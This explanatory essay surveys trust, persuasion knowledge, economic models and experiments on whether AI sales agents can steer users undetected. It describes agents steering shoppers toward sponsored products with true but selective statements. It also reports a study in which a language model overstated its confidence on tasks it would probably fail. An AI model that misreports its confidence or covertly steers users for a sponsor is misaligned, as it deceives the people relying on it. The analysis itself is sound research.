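# Can persuasive AI agents exploit users' trust without being noticed?

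## What the question asks and where it came from

A persuasive agent is software that talks with users and is built or instructed to change what they believe, choose or buy. A chatbot that recommends products is a simple example. The worry is that people may trust these agents in a way they would not trust a salesperson, and that whoever runs the agent can profit from that extra trust.

A shopper asks an assistant for a light laptop that isn't too expensive. Several models fit, but one manufacturer pays the assistant's operator for each sale, and the operator has instructed the assistant to list that model first and describe it warmly. Everything the assistant tells her about the laptop is true, and she buys it. It may suit her well. This is still steering, which means moving a user toward an option because it benefits the seller or sponsor, whether or not it suits the user.

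She might not have noticed the attempt to persuade her, because she had simply asked a question and got an answer. Or she might have noticed the enthusiasm but not the financial interest behind it, and taken the warm description as a sign that the laptop was good. Or she might have missed the effect on her choice. She may know all about the commission and still believe that she would have picked the same laptop anyway, when a neutral list would have led her to another.

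A shopper can notice any one of these and miss the others. The word "sponsored" next to the laptop tells her that someone paid, but leaves her guessing how far the payment moved her. She may also spot a sales pitch and get the interest wrong, thinking that the shop wants to clear old stock. The effect is the hardest to see from the inside, because she never observes the purchase she would otherwise have made. A researcher can estimate it by comparing shoppers who met a steering agent with shoppers who met a neutral one; the shopper herself has nothing to compare. So when a study reports that users "did not notice", it matters a good deal what the researchers asked them. (Philosophers also dispute whether an influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, which is a different matter from whether people in fact detect it.)

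### Why trust lowers checking

Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when things go wrong. People feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates this contrast with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to noon every day, and starts using this as the signal to go and teach. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the lecturer has no complaint, but would have one if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't.

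Trusting an adviser means expecting the adviser to be both competent and willing to do what one is counting on. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for professionalism alone. Similarly, a shopper can trust an AI assistant without imagining that it is fond of her, as long as she supposes that it is working for her.

Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness gives some grounds for supposing this. He argues that trustworthy people make our interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue, and an operator who hopes the shopper will return next week fits that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that applies rather well to paid recommendations: someone can keep a relationship going while ignoring the other person's interests in ways that person cannot see. The operator has good reason to make sure the assistant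 gets the battery life right, since the shopper will find out if it is wrong, but she will probably never find out how the list was ordered.

Past a certain point, the more we monitor someone, the less we can be said to trust them. Nguyen goes further and describes a form of trust in which we rely on a source and stop thinking about whether it is reliable. For example, Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it. Not checking the items saves effort, but it also means that the company hosting the document could add an item and probably get it bought.

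Nguyen admits that philosophers who work on trust tend to find it bizarre to talk of trusting a rope or a search engine, and he offers his account as one form of trust among several. The dispute changes little for the shopper. Whether she trusts the software, the company or both, trust here means relying on an adviser she believes is competent and acts in her interest, and so checking its advice less. This is reasonable, because if she had to verify every recommendation, she might as well have done the research herself.

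### How people defend themselves against sellers

People have a defence against human sellers that does not require checking the facts. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored "persuasion knowledge", which is what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, people use it alongside what they know about the particular persuader and the product. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* illustrate these three kinds of knowledge with a car buyer who knows something about cars, knows that the dealer wants to make as much as possible on each sale, and recognises "another customer is interested" as a sales tactic.

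She develops this defence over years of shopping and watching other people get talked into things, as she learns what tactics sellers use. When a salesperson tries one of these tactics on her, she recognises it and treats the remark about demand for the car as an attempt to make a sale rather than as news. She then gives the remark less weight, and perhaps trusts the salesperson less too.

Any of these steps can fail. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people draw on persuasion knowledge only when they infer that a salesperson's behavior may have a persuasive motive. In their account, how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the customer has to spare both affect whether this happens. A buyer who is busy comparing processors may know sales tactics well and still not think of them.

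People also differ in how alert they are to manipulation. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on gains. The two groups rated a brand alike when cues made manipulative intent obvious or gave no hint of it. When the cues only hinted at manipulation, the loss-avoiders rated the brand more harshly, but this difference disappeared once the experimenters primed the gain-seekers to be suspicious. If an AI agent steers users without hinting at an ulterior motive, then even wary users have no cue to make them suspicious.

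People who recognise a persuasion attempt do not always discount it. Across four studies, *Beyond Skepticism* found that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make people find a seller more credible, whereas most earlier research had assumed that persuasion knowledge and scepticism go together. So if users in an experiment keep buying a sponsored product after being told about the sponsorship, that does not show they failed to understand it, because they may have understood and not minded.

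In the model, people who know little about a product rely more on what they know about persuasion, as Chen Xing notes. Someone who asks an assistant which laptop to buy often does so because she doesn't know much about laptops. She would then have to rely on her knowledge of how assistants sell things, and she may know very little about that.

### Early work on persuasive computers

Computer scientists were discussing a version of this problem in the 1990s. Reeves and Nass laid the psychological groundwork in *The Media Equation* (1996), concluding from a long series of experiments that people treat computers and other media as they treat real people. Their subjects were polite to computers and reacted differently to male and female computer voices. *Talking body* reviews related studies, which found that people preferred computers that flattered them.

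The politeness experiment, first published in 1994, illustrates the method. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and then praised its own tutoring. The students rated the tutoring either on that same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to be kinder about an interviewer when the interviewer is the one asking, and the students behaved as if this applied to the computer. The group of ten who answered on the same computer rated the tutoring 5.6 out of 10, while the group of ten who answered on the other rated it 4.5.

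Fogg, who had worked with Nass on several of these studies, turned to persuasion. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours. Persuasion in this sense requires intent, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg argued that because machines have no intentions of their own, their intent comes from the people who design them, supply them to others, or adopt them to change themselves.

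One device can carry several of these intentions at once, as the assistant in the laptop case might. Suppose the shopper used it to stay within a budget. She knows about that purpose because it is hers. The manufacturer has a separate purpose, which the conversation may not reveal. Fogg noted that people may fail to perceive intent where it exists. His main remedy was education, because he thought people who know about persuasive computers are better able to recognise their tactics, and Friestad and Wright's model supports this view.

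Two years later, Heckman and Wobbrock (2000), a lawyer and a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the clearest early warning about shopping. *Put Your Best Face Forward* looked at the lifelike sales characters that a handful of companies were starting to build for websites. It argued that consumers might unwittingly treat these characters as competent and trustworthy counterparts, and traced the danger to three human tendencies.

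People personify objects such as their cars, which they name, and can respond socially even to a crude stick figure, so a designer only needs to make an agent roughly lifelike. People also trust specialists, and they extend that trust to machines that merely claim a speciality. Heckman and Wobbrock thought a car buyer would believe an animated racing driver sooner than an animated animal. And people form relationships with things that cannot reciprocate. The evidence was the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s whose owners built online graveyards for it.

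Although much of the paper concerns cartoon characters with gestures and facial expressions, and so looks dated, Heckman and Wobbrock also counted a text-only program as lifelike if it used natural language. They thought language was arguably the strongest human quality a machine could have. They also quoted the technologist Jaron Lanier, who had predicted in 1995 that once people saw the world through agents, advertising would become "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever". The laptop manufacturer's commission is roughly the kind of bribe Lanier predicted.

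Heckman and Wobbrock's strongest point concerns American law, which lets a salesperson "puff", or praise goods in general terms, without liability, on the grounds that reasonable consumers rely little on a merchant's praise of its own products. In effect, the law assumes that buyers have persuasion knowledge and use it. If shoppers see an agent as an adviser rather than a merchant, that assumption fails, and they may mistake puffery for advice. For guidance on which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, Heckman and Wobbrock pointed designers to the ethical principles that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published in 1999.

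They had no evidence about sales and ran no experiment with shoppers. Their argument relies heavily on Reeves and Nass, whose findings have since had mixed support. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the usual name for the theory.) Ratings were 5.7 whether participants gave them on the same computer or the other one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it, though she allows that modern participants may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both. Either explanation is a problem for Reeves and Nass, who held that the response was automatic and unaffected by experience. The result is weaker evidence about chatbots.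 *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) takes the failed replication into account and still expects social responses to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give far richer social cues.

### Two rival expectations

This history supports two opposite predictions about the shopper. One is that people are less guarded with machines than with salespeople. She learned her defences by dealing with human sellers, and an assistant has no shop floor or sales manner to remind her of them. In the later book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg listed ethical concerns peculiar to computers, including that their novelty can mask persuasive intent and that persuaders can exploit their good reputation. Because trust also makes her check less, an agent could steer her with very little resistance.

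The other prediction is that people carry their suspicion over to machines, or trust machines less to begin with. People's persuasion knowledge keeps growing as new tactics appear. Followers of Instagram influencers once read their posts as tips from a friend, but began to see them as advertising after learning about sponsorship. People could come to see assistants' recommendations as advertising too, and sooner, since they already know that technology companies sell advertising. There is also some evidence that people trust machines less from the start. *One size fits all?* (2026) cites experiments with economic games in which people cooperated more with other humans than with robots. This evidence is weak, because people who cooperate less with a robot may still trust its product recommendations.

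Reeves and Nass's work fits both predictions about equally well, though it is often taken to favour the first. If people treat a computer as they would treat a person in the same role, they should be as guarded with a computer salesperson as with a human one. The failure to replicate is just as ambiguous. A shopper who sees the assistant as a mere tool will not feel flattered by it or attached to it, but she will not look for its motives either, and on Campbell and Kirmani's account, inferring a motive triggers the defence.

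A lot depends on whom a shopper thinks she is dealing with. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked whether people at a computer respond to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer behind it. The difference matters when an assistant is steering a shopper, because one who has the company in mind can ask what it gains from the sale, while one who thinks only of the assistant may see no one to suspect. The answer probably varies with the setting, even for the same person. She might be on her guard with a chatbot on a manufacturer's website, but not with the general assistant that helped her with her tax return last week.

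## Economic models of an adviser who profits from being trusted

Hardin's account of trustworthiness has a counterpart in economics. An adviser who gives bad advice loses customers, so one who wants customers next year has a reason to be honest this year. The formal version goes back to *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which showed that a little uncertainty about what a player wants can make a reputation worth building. If the argument always held, the laptop shopper would have little to worry about, because the assistant's operator would not risk losing her as a customer for one commission. Three later models, none of them about software, help show when it holds.

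### Building trust and cashing in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who gains when she chooses badly. They deal with each other repeatedly, and some decisions matter more than others. She can't rely on the adviser's claim to be a friend, since an enemy would claim the same. She can judge only by the adviser's record, and an enemy can build a good one by telling the truth for a while.

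A simplified version of the enemy's decision needs only three quantities. Let g be what the enemy gains from a lie today, V what her future trust is worth to it, and q the chance that the lie costs it that trust. Lying pays when

g > q × V

In Sobel's model a lie is always detected, so q is 1. Suppose the operator of a shopping assistant could earn $2 by pushing a poor charging cable on a shopper now and $60 by pushing a poor laptop on her next month. Pushing the cable would forfeit the $60, so the assistant recommends the best cable. When she wants a laptop, only $10 in later commissions remains, so the assistant recommends the poor one. Sobel says that the adviser "cashes in" on its reputation.

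The good cable told the shopper almost nothing about whether to trust the adviser on the laptop, because a friend and an enemy would have recommended the same cable. This is a problem for the seemingly sensible approach of trying an adviser out on small things first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that when the potential conflict of interest is large, it is best to start with small stakes and increase them. In its model, though, the person taking the advice is the one who may be biased, so the result applies only loosely here. Small stakes also work in that model because the biased party behaves well while larger ones lie ahead, which doesn't protect someone about to make her largest purchase.

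At least the enemy in Sobel's model gets only one betrayal. A friend never lies, so the first lie gives the enemy away.

### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) removes that protection. It models insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move share prices. Their own information is noisy, so even an honest guru is sometimes wrong. When a forecast fails, investors can't tell whether the guru lied or made a mistake. They trust the guru somewhat less, but a run of honest forecasts can win the trust back. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

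Noise makes q small in the formula. If pushing a poor cable has only a one in fifty chance of losing the shopper's trust, the operator's expected loss is $1.20, so steering her for $2 becomes profitable. Shopping advice is noisy in this way, since a laptop may disappoint her because the assistant pushed it, because the reviews were wrong, or because she described her needs badly.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI agents. In their model, an agent tells a user how confident it is of succeeding at a task, and earns a fee if she hands it the task. They proved that in a two-round version, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure to an honest mistake, so an agent that expected to fail could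 claim confidence without harming its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's place and gave it the true probability of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, though it bluffed less often than the theory predicted in cases where it was expected to bluff every time. They calculated that this kind of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a sophisticated user could not recover most of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The agent here profits from being used rather than from selling a particular product, so the problem differs from the laptop shopper's, but in both cases failures look like honest mistakes.

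### How many purchases it takes to tell

A rough calculation shows how slowly a single user would find out. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study. Suppose an honest assistant picks a suitable product 80% of the time. Another assistant steers in a fifth of cases, and its steered recommendations suit the buyer only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72

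The shopper wants to know which of the two she has. A good purchase is slightly more likely with the honest assistant, so each one multiplies the odds that she has the steering assistant by 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. A bad purchase multiplies them by 0.28/0.20, or 1.4. If the assistant is in fact steering her, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.72 × ln 0.9 + 0.28 × ln 1.4 ≈ 0.018

per purchase. The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. To get from even odds to 20 to 1 she needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes roughly 160 purchases. At one purchase a week, that is about three years.

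Some users would take much longer, because luck has a large effect over so few purchases. After 160 purchases, about one steered user in eight would still have a record suggesting that the assistant was honest. A user who starts at even odds is also already suspicious. One who starts by thinking there is a one in twenty chance that the assistant steers would need about 320 purchases, so steering can go on for longer when the user trusts the assistant more at the outset.

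She also needs to know that an honest assistant would be right 80% of the time. Otherwise, 72% could simply be the record of an honest assistant that isn't very good. (The user in *The Confidence Game* must also learn about honesty and ability at once.) It would help her far more to know which recommendations the assistant had steered. Those are right 40% of the time, whereas an honest assistant's would be right 80% of the time. About eight steered recommendations, which she would collect in about forty purchases, would be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1.

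An auditor who pools many users' records doesn't have to wait for any one user to make many purchases. One purchase from each of 160 users provides as much evidence as 160 purchases by one user, if the assistant treats them all alike. An operator could make detection harder by steering only some users. If it steered a tenth of them, at the same rate as before, overall accuracy would fall only to 79.2%, and the auditor would need about 15,000 purchases unless she could guess which users to check.

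All of this assumes that someone eventually learns whether the advice was good. The shopper will learn whether her laptop works, but probably not whether a better one was available for the same price. If the assistant steers her between two laptops that both work, a longer record of purchases won't help her detect it. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) describes an extreme case in which people know neither the facts nor the sender's motives. A dishonest sender can send the messages that an honest one would plausibly send if the facts were different, and people cannot tell the two cases apart however many messages they receive. In this model, letting people check facts does not limit the problem, but a sender's concern for its reputation can.

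### Persuading a buyer who knows the policy

In the models so far, the buyer lacks information about the adviser. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), she knows everything except whether the product suits her, including how the adviser decides what to recommend and that this policy serves the seller. The adviser can still influence whether she buys, even though she draws the correct conclusions from what she knows.

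Their example is a prosecutor persuading a judge, but the same numbers work for a product. Suppose the product suits 30 buyers in 100, and a buyer is willing to buy if it is at least as likely as not to suit her. With no advice nobody buys, because 30% is too low. An agent that recommends the product only to people it suits sells to 30. But it can do better by also recommending it to 3/7 of the other 70, which adds another 30 people. The chance that the product suits someone who gets a recommendation is then

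0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This leaves her indifferent between buying and not buying, and the model assumes that an indifferent buyer does what the seller prefers. So 60 people buy, although everyone knows the product suits only 30.

| Policy | Recommendations per 100 buyers | Share of recommendations that are right | Sales | Buyers who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | n/a | 0 | 70 |
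| Recommend only where it suits | 30 | 100% | 30 | 100 |
| Seller's best policy | 60 | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Recommend to everyone | 100 | 30% | 0 | 70 |

The last column shows how many people buy a product that suits them or turn down one that doesn't. Under the seller's best policy, 70 people choose correctly, the same number as with no adviser, so the seller gets all the benefit of the agent's useful information.

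More demanding buyers limit the agent's sales. If they buy only when they are 75% sure, the agent can sell to at most 40 people in 100 (0.30/0.75). On average, buyers still gain nothing from the advice, because the agent makes them only just sure enough to buy.

The buyer in this example has noticed that the agent is trying to persuade her and knows whose interest it serves. She follows the recommendation anyway, because ignoring it would leave her no better off. She can't tell whether she is one of the 30 people the product suits or one of the 30 it doesn't. So telling users about a sponsor, or even about the whole policy, doesn't necessarily stop the agent from steering them, though they would know how much a recommendation is worth.

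Steering people with only true statements, as in the laptop case, can still be deception under the definitions in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019). Sobel defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it.

### Whether the adviser can commit

The 60% figure depends on the agent sticking to its policy. Once buyers act on its recommendations, the operator would earn more by recommending the product to everyone. Rational buyers would expect this and ignore the recommendations, and sales would fall to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the adviser can commit to a policy, and they give cases where this is reasonable. For example, prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit a trial's design to the regulator before running it. They also prove that an adviser who cannot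 commit never gains more from persuasion than one who can, so 60% is the upper limit when buyers are rational.

An operator can write a rule into software once and apply it in millions of conversations, but that doesn't by itself commit the operator to the rule. The operator can change it overnight, and users would see neither the old version nor the new one. The commitment assumption requires buyers to know the policy, which they don't if the instruction is hidden.

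A public track record could be used instead, but it falls short when buyers compare past recommendations with outcomes, as Pei (2020) explains in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*. Buyers can see that a recommendation was wrong, but not whether it was one of the 3/7 that the policy allows. To keep the adviser in line, they must sometimes punish it even when it has followed the policy, which costs it money however patient it is.

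The adviser does better if buyers suspect that it might have scruples. Pei gives the adviser a private psychological cost of lying, which buyers can only guess at. Let p be the share of cases in which the product suits the buyer, and c the largest cost of lying that buyers think possible, as a fraction of the adviser's gain from a sale. A patient adviser with no scruples at all can then sell in at most about

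p × (1 + c / (2p + c(1 − 2p)))

of cases. With p at 30%, an adviser known to have no scruples sells to 30% of buyers at most, the same as if it were honest. If buyers think it might have a lying cost half as large as its gain, the limit rises to about 49%, and as c approaches 1 it approaches the full 60%. An unscrupulous adviser gains from the mere possibility that it has a conscience. It is hard to say what this means for a chatbot, but users who believe that a company trained its assistant to be honest may give it the same opening.

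### Whether buyers reason by Bayes' rule

Real shoppers don't calculate like this, and they may trust an agent too little or too much. Very suspicious buyers ignore good advice. Buyers who take every recommendation at face value can lose much more than in the model, because the 60% ceiling doesn't apply to them. An agent could recommend the product to all 100 such buyers and sell it to the 70 it doesn't suit. If people really are less guarded with machines, the danger is greater than the model suggests.

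Mell (2015), in *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time*, studied a long-lived seller whose customers follow a simple behavioural rule instead of reasoning fully. Mell found that, under certain conditions, a cut-off level of reputation determines when the seller betrays them. An operator with detailed records could estimate such a cut-off more easily than a human salesperson could.

Applying Bayes' rule may also be impractical. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post about persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that in most cases nobody could define the set of possible states of the world that the model requires. The states are easy to define for one product, which either suits the buyer or doesn't, but a conversation about which laptop to buy may change what she thinks a laptop is for. The example is best read as proof that a well-informed buyer can be steered. Estimating how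 many people an assistant would steer would require experiments.

### When reputation keeps an adviser honest

The case for reputation is stronger than these models may suggest. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) summarises the best-known result, by Fudenberg and Levine in 1989, that a patient player can do almost as well through reputation as by committing to its preferred policy. The paper also stresses that this depends heavily on the player expecting to play for a very long time. A large company that hopes to sell its assistant for decades fits that description fairly well. It also has millions of users who could all stop trusting it after one leaked instruction, and their trust is worth far more to it than the commission on a laptop.

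Such a company has a very large V, but the formula multiplies V by q, which is close to zero for some kinds of steering. Reputation therefore protects the shopper better from being misled about battery life than from being steered by the order of the list. This protection also weakens when V shrinks, which happens when a company is running out of money or about to leave the business, or when rival assistants take commissions too and a disappointed user has nowhere better to go.

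A concern for reputation can even make an honest adviser's advice worse. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an honest adviser who recommends what a biased one would recommend loses reputation, even when the recommendation turns out to be right. An honest assistant might therefore avoid recommending the sponsor's laptop when it is the best choice, so as not to look biased. Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of reputation, which makes biased advisers behave better and helps people learn which advisers are biased. The loss can be larger or smaller than the benefits, depending on the model's parameters.

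Benabou and Laroque concluded that when people can't easily verify whether insiders are telling the truth, reputation may not be enough and restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary. The equivalent for shopping assistants would be a limit on what the operator can earn from a particular choice. This limit would lower g, and it would work even if nobody caught the assistant steering users.

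## Experiments comparing human and machine sellers

How much an agent can gain by steering people depends on how guarded they already are, which economic models can't determine. Researchers have compared human and machine sellers for about twenty years, with conflicting results. In some experiments, shoppers believe a sales pitch more readily when it comes from a machine. In others, most customers who would have bought something decide not to once they learn they are talking to a machine.

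### How far shoppers distrust salespeople

Consumers have little trust in human sellers to begin with. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 9% for national politicians and 33% for auto mechanics.

Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke studied this distrust in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007). As Chan describes it, 102 students bought sunglasses from a kiosk at the University of British Columbia. Clerks told some students before they paid, and others afterwards, that the sunglasses really suited them. The rest got only small talk. All the students then rated how trustworthy the clerk was.

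The students distrusted the clerk even though the compliment came after the customer had paid, too late to help close the sale. Main, Dahl and Darke call this a "sinister attribution error" because the students reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted. Their distrust may not have been entirely an error, since a clerk might flatter a customer who has already paid so that she will come back, or at least won't ask for a refund.

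*Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2005), the thesis behind this work, used both written scenarios and real purchases. People who read a scenario were too suspicious of compliments that came after the purchase. Real shoppers paid even less attention to the timing and reacted simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. It helped only slightly if the clerk had said something unfavourable first.

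Distrust also spreads from one seller to another. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, reports a second study, by Darke and Robin Ritchie, in which a deceptive advertisement made people respond worse to later advertisements, including those from other advertisers. The effect was still present 24 hours later.

Suspicion of flattery doesn't seem to extend so easily to machines. Usman, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *The Persuasive Power of AI Ingratiation* that flattery from an AI made consumers more willing to accept its product recommendations. They suggest that people want to believe nice things about themselves, which gives them a reason to regard an AI's compliments as especially accurate and objective. The result isn't directly comparable with the sunglasses kiosk study, because students there rated the clerk's trustworthiness, while Usman and colleagues looked at whether people accepted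 a recommendation. Still, shoppers who would question a clerk's motives for a compliment may accept the same compliment from an AI as objective.

### The belief that machines have nothing to gain

In 2005, long before chatbots could hold much of a conversation, Komiak, Wang and Benbasat compared people's trust in virtual and human salespeople. According to *Persuasive product recommendation*, by Zanker, Bricman and colleagues, they found people trusted the virtual ones slightly more. Two of the main reasons were that customers felt in control of the process and that a virtual salesperson earns no commission.

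A shop still profits from what its virtual salesperson sells. Zanker and colleagues describe Mortimer, a virtual salesperson that an online Cuban cigar shop introduced in 2003. Afterwards, customers bought more from lesser-known makers, and one obscure cigar rose from 22nd to 2nd in the sales ranking. On more than a quarter of orders, customers ticked a box saying Mortimer had helped them. There was no control group, so other things may have contributed to the change. The cigar's rise also seems to have an innocent explanation, since its taste and how long it took to smoke led Mortimer to recommend it to people who had never smoked. But a shop owner could have used the same tool to clear unsold stock.

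The main modern evidence comes from *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025). In five experiments where someone was plainly trying to make a sale, consumers considered an AI assistant's messages more credible than a human's. Most earlier research had found that consumers respond better to human sales assistants than to AI ones. Hwang, Lee and Yoon attribute their result to a lay belief that AI assistants are less likely to have hidden motives, which makes people less suspicious. The gap shrank when the AI came with company-specific information, because this led people to think about the company and what it might be hiding.

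This result seems to depend on an obvious sales attempt. *Can AI be suspicious?* (2022), a doctoral thesis that Yoon supervised, also found that an AI's message was more credible than a human's in a highly suspicious sales situation, but less credible in a less suspicious one. Customising the AI made it less credible, because people saw it as representing the firm. Human sellers could regain some credibility by using more complex sentences, which made people less suspicious of them.

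Other researchers have found the same lay belief. MSI's *Can Robots Persuade People to Buy Products?*, a research summary for marketers, reports that people do not attribute autonomous goals, free will or intentions to artificial agents. *AI versus Human* found that people regard an AI influencer as directed by others and do not read any larger purpose into what it does. For example, they see that it is showing them a handbag but do not ask why.

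Fogg would have agreed that this belief is right about the software, but people who think that others direct an AI ought to wonder who those others are. Yet in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, people became more suspicious of the AI when something reminded them of the company, which suggests that many had not been thinking about the company before.

### How large the difference is

*AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) measures this effect in livestream shopping, a format popular in China in which a presenter sells products on live video. In the first of two experiments, 200 people watched a 30-second clip about a water cup from an invented brand. Half saw a human presenter, and the other half saw a digital avatar of the same person with the same script, clothes and gestures but an AI-generated voice. For half of each group, a discount coupon and a countdown timer popped up during the clip.

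Viewers rated the human's intent to persuade them 0.79 points higher than the avatar's, on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of perceived intent went with 0.40 points more suspicion, and each extra point of suspicion went with 0.55 points less intention to buy. Multiplying these gives the cost to the human seller:

0.79 × 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 points

The average combines very different results for the two versions of the clip. The loss was 0.32 points with the coupon and timer, but only 0.03 without them, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the avatar's advantage appeared only when the selling was pushy.

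The second experiment, also with 200 people, varied whose account the clip appeared on. When the presenter came from an independent agency and worked on commission, the human seller's disadvantage was 0.61 points. On the brand's official account it fell to 0.11, again too small to distinguish from zero. This looks like Hwang and colleagues' result with company information, but they explain theirs differently, arguing that a reminder of the company makes people warier of the machine. *AI vs. Human Streamers* proposes that a brand's own account makes people less wary of the human, whose sales talk now seems like part of the job. Either change would close the gap, but more wariness of the machine would protect shoppers better, while less wariness of the human would leave them worse protected.

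The figures of 0.17 and 0.61 points estimate only the part of the avatar's effect on buying intentions that passes through perceived intent and suspicion, not how much more viewers wanted the cup overall when the avatar sold it. In the second experiment, the presenter made no detectable difference to buying intentions apart from that route. The later links in the route are correlations, because the experimenters randomly assigned people to a presenter but couldn't randomly assign suspicion. Someone who disliked the cup from the start might have reported both more suspicion and less desire to buy it.

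Many viewers were also unsure whether the seller was an AI or a human. In the first experiment, they rated the avatar 3.52 on average and the human 5.98, on a scale from 1 (definitely an AI) to 7 (definitely human). A more obviously artificial seller might have produced a larger effect.

### Where machines do worse

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the calls followed a tight script. When customers were not told that the chatbot was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut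 purchases by more than 79.7%.

Disclosing that the seller was a chatbot lowered sales, which suggests that people don't simply trust machines more than salespeople. Luo and colleagues found that customers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew it was one, although its actual competence was the same. Customers who learned about the chatbot later reacted less strongly, as did those who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same test today might well find a smaller drop in sales.

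De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, had people chat with working chatbots that performed flawlessly. Disclosing that the seller was a chatbot lowered people's trust in the firm, which made them less inclined to buy. These effects disappeared when the chatbot had a more sociable style. In another experiment, disclosure during the chat lowered trust among people with a strong prejudice against non-human entities, but disclosure before the chat did not.

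That last result seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, who found that early disclosure hurt sales more than late disclosure. A likely reason is that the financial company's customers hadn't asked for the sales call, so hearing at the outset that the caller was a machine gave them an easy excuse to hang up, whereas De Cicco and colleagues' participants had agreed to chat.

People also become warier when a machine asks them for personal information. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people in all. Consumers who gave personal information to an AI trusted the brand less than those who gave it to a human. They assumed the AI would share the information with a larger audience, and so felt more exploited. The effect was stronger among people who worried about privacy,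 and weaker when the company promised confidentiality or gave the AI human features.

This study involved no sales pitch, so it doesn't directly contradict Hwang and colleagues, and the same belief may explain both results. Lefkeli and colleagues reason that people do not see AI as a social agent. That belief makes an AI seem free of ulterior motives when it recommends something. When the AI collects personal details, the belief makes it seem like a channel that passes them to the company and anyone else who might receive them.

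In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026), who works for a company that monitors how AI assistants talk about brands, briefly summarizes some newer work on profit motives. Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product that an AI recommends, compared with one that a human recommends. Yang, Gu and Chen (2023) described a commercial penalty for sales agents that seem to pursue profit single-mindedly. *You plan to manipulate me* (Liu, Wang and Zhu, 2025) examines AI-assisted selling through persuasion knowledge, and Tannenbaum cites it as further evidence that an obvious profit motive changes how consumers react.

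A profit motive might look worse in a machine than in a salesperson on commission, who may also like the customer or feel ashamed of selling her something useless. If people think an AI has no feelings or aims of its own, and they learn that its operator built it to maximise profit, they have no reason to expect anything to hold it back.

AI sellers have also done badly in real livestreams, as UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* reports. Yanwen Wang and colleagues compared sales of 328 products from a fashion retailer before and after it introduced digital presenters. Human presenters promoted 74 of the products, digital ones promoted 72, and 182 had no presenter. The human presenters raised sales considerably, while the digital ones did barely better than no presenter. This gap may overstate the human presenters' advantage if the retailer gave them the products it expected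 to sell well.

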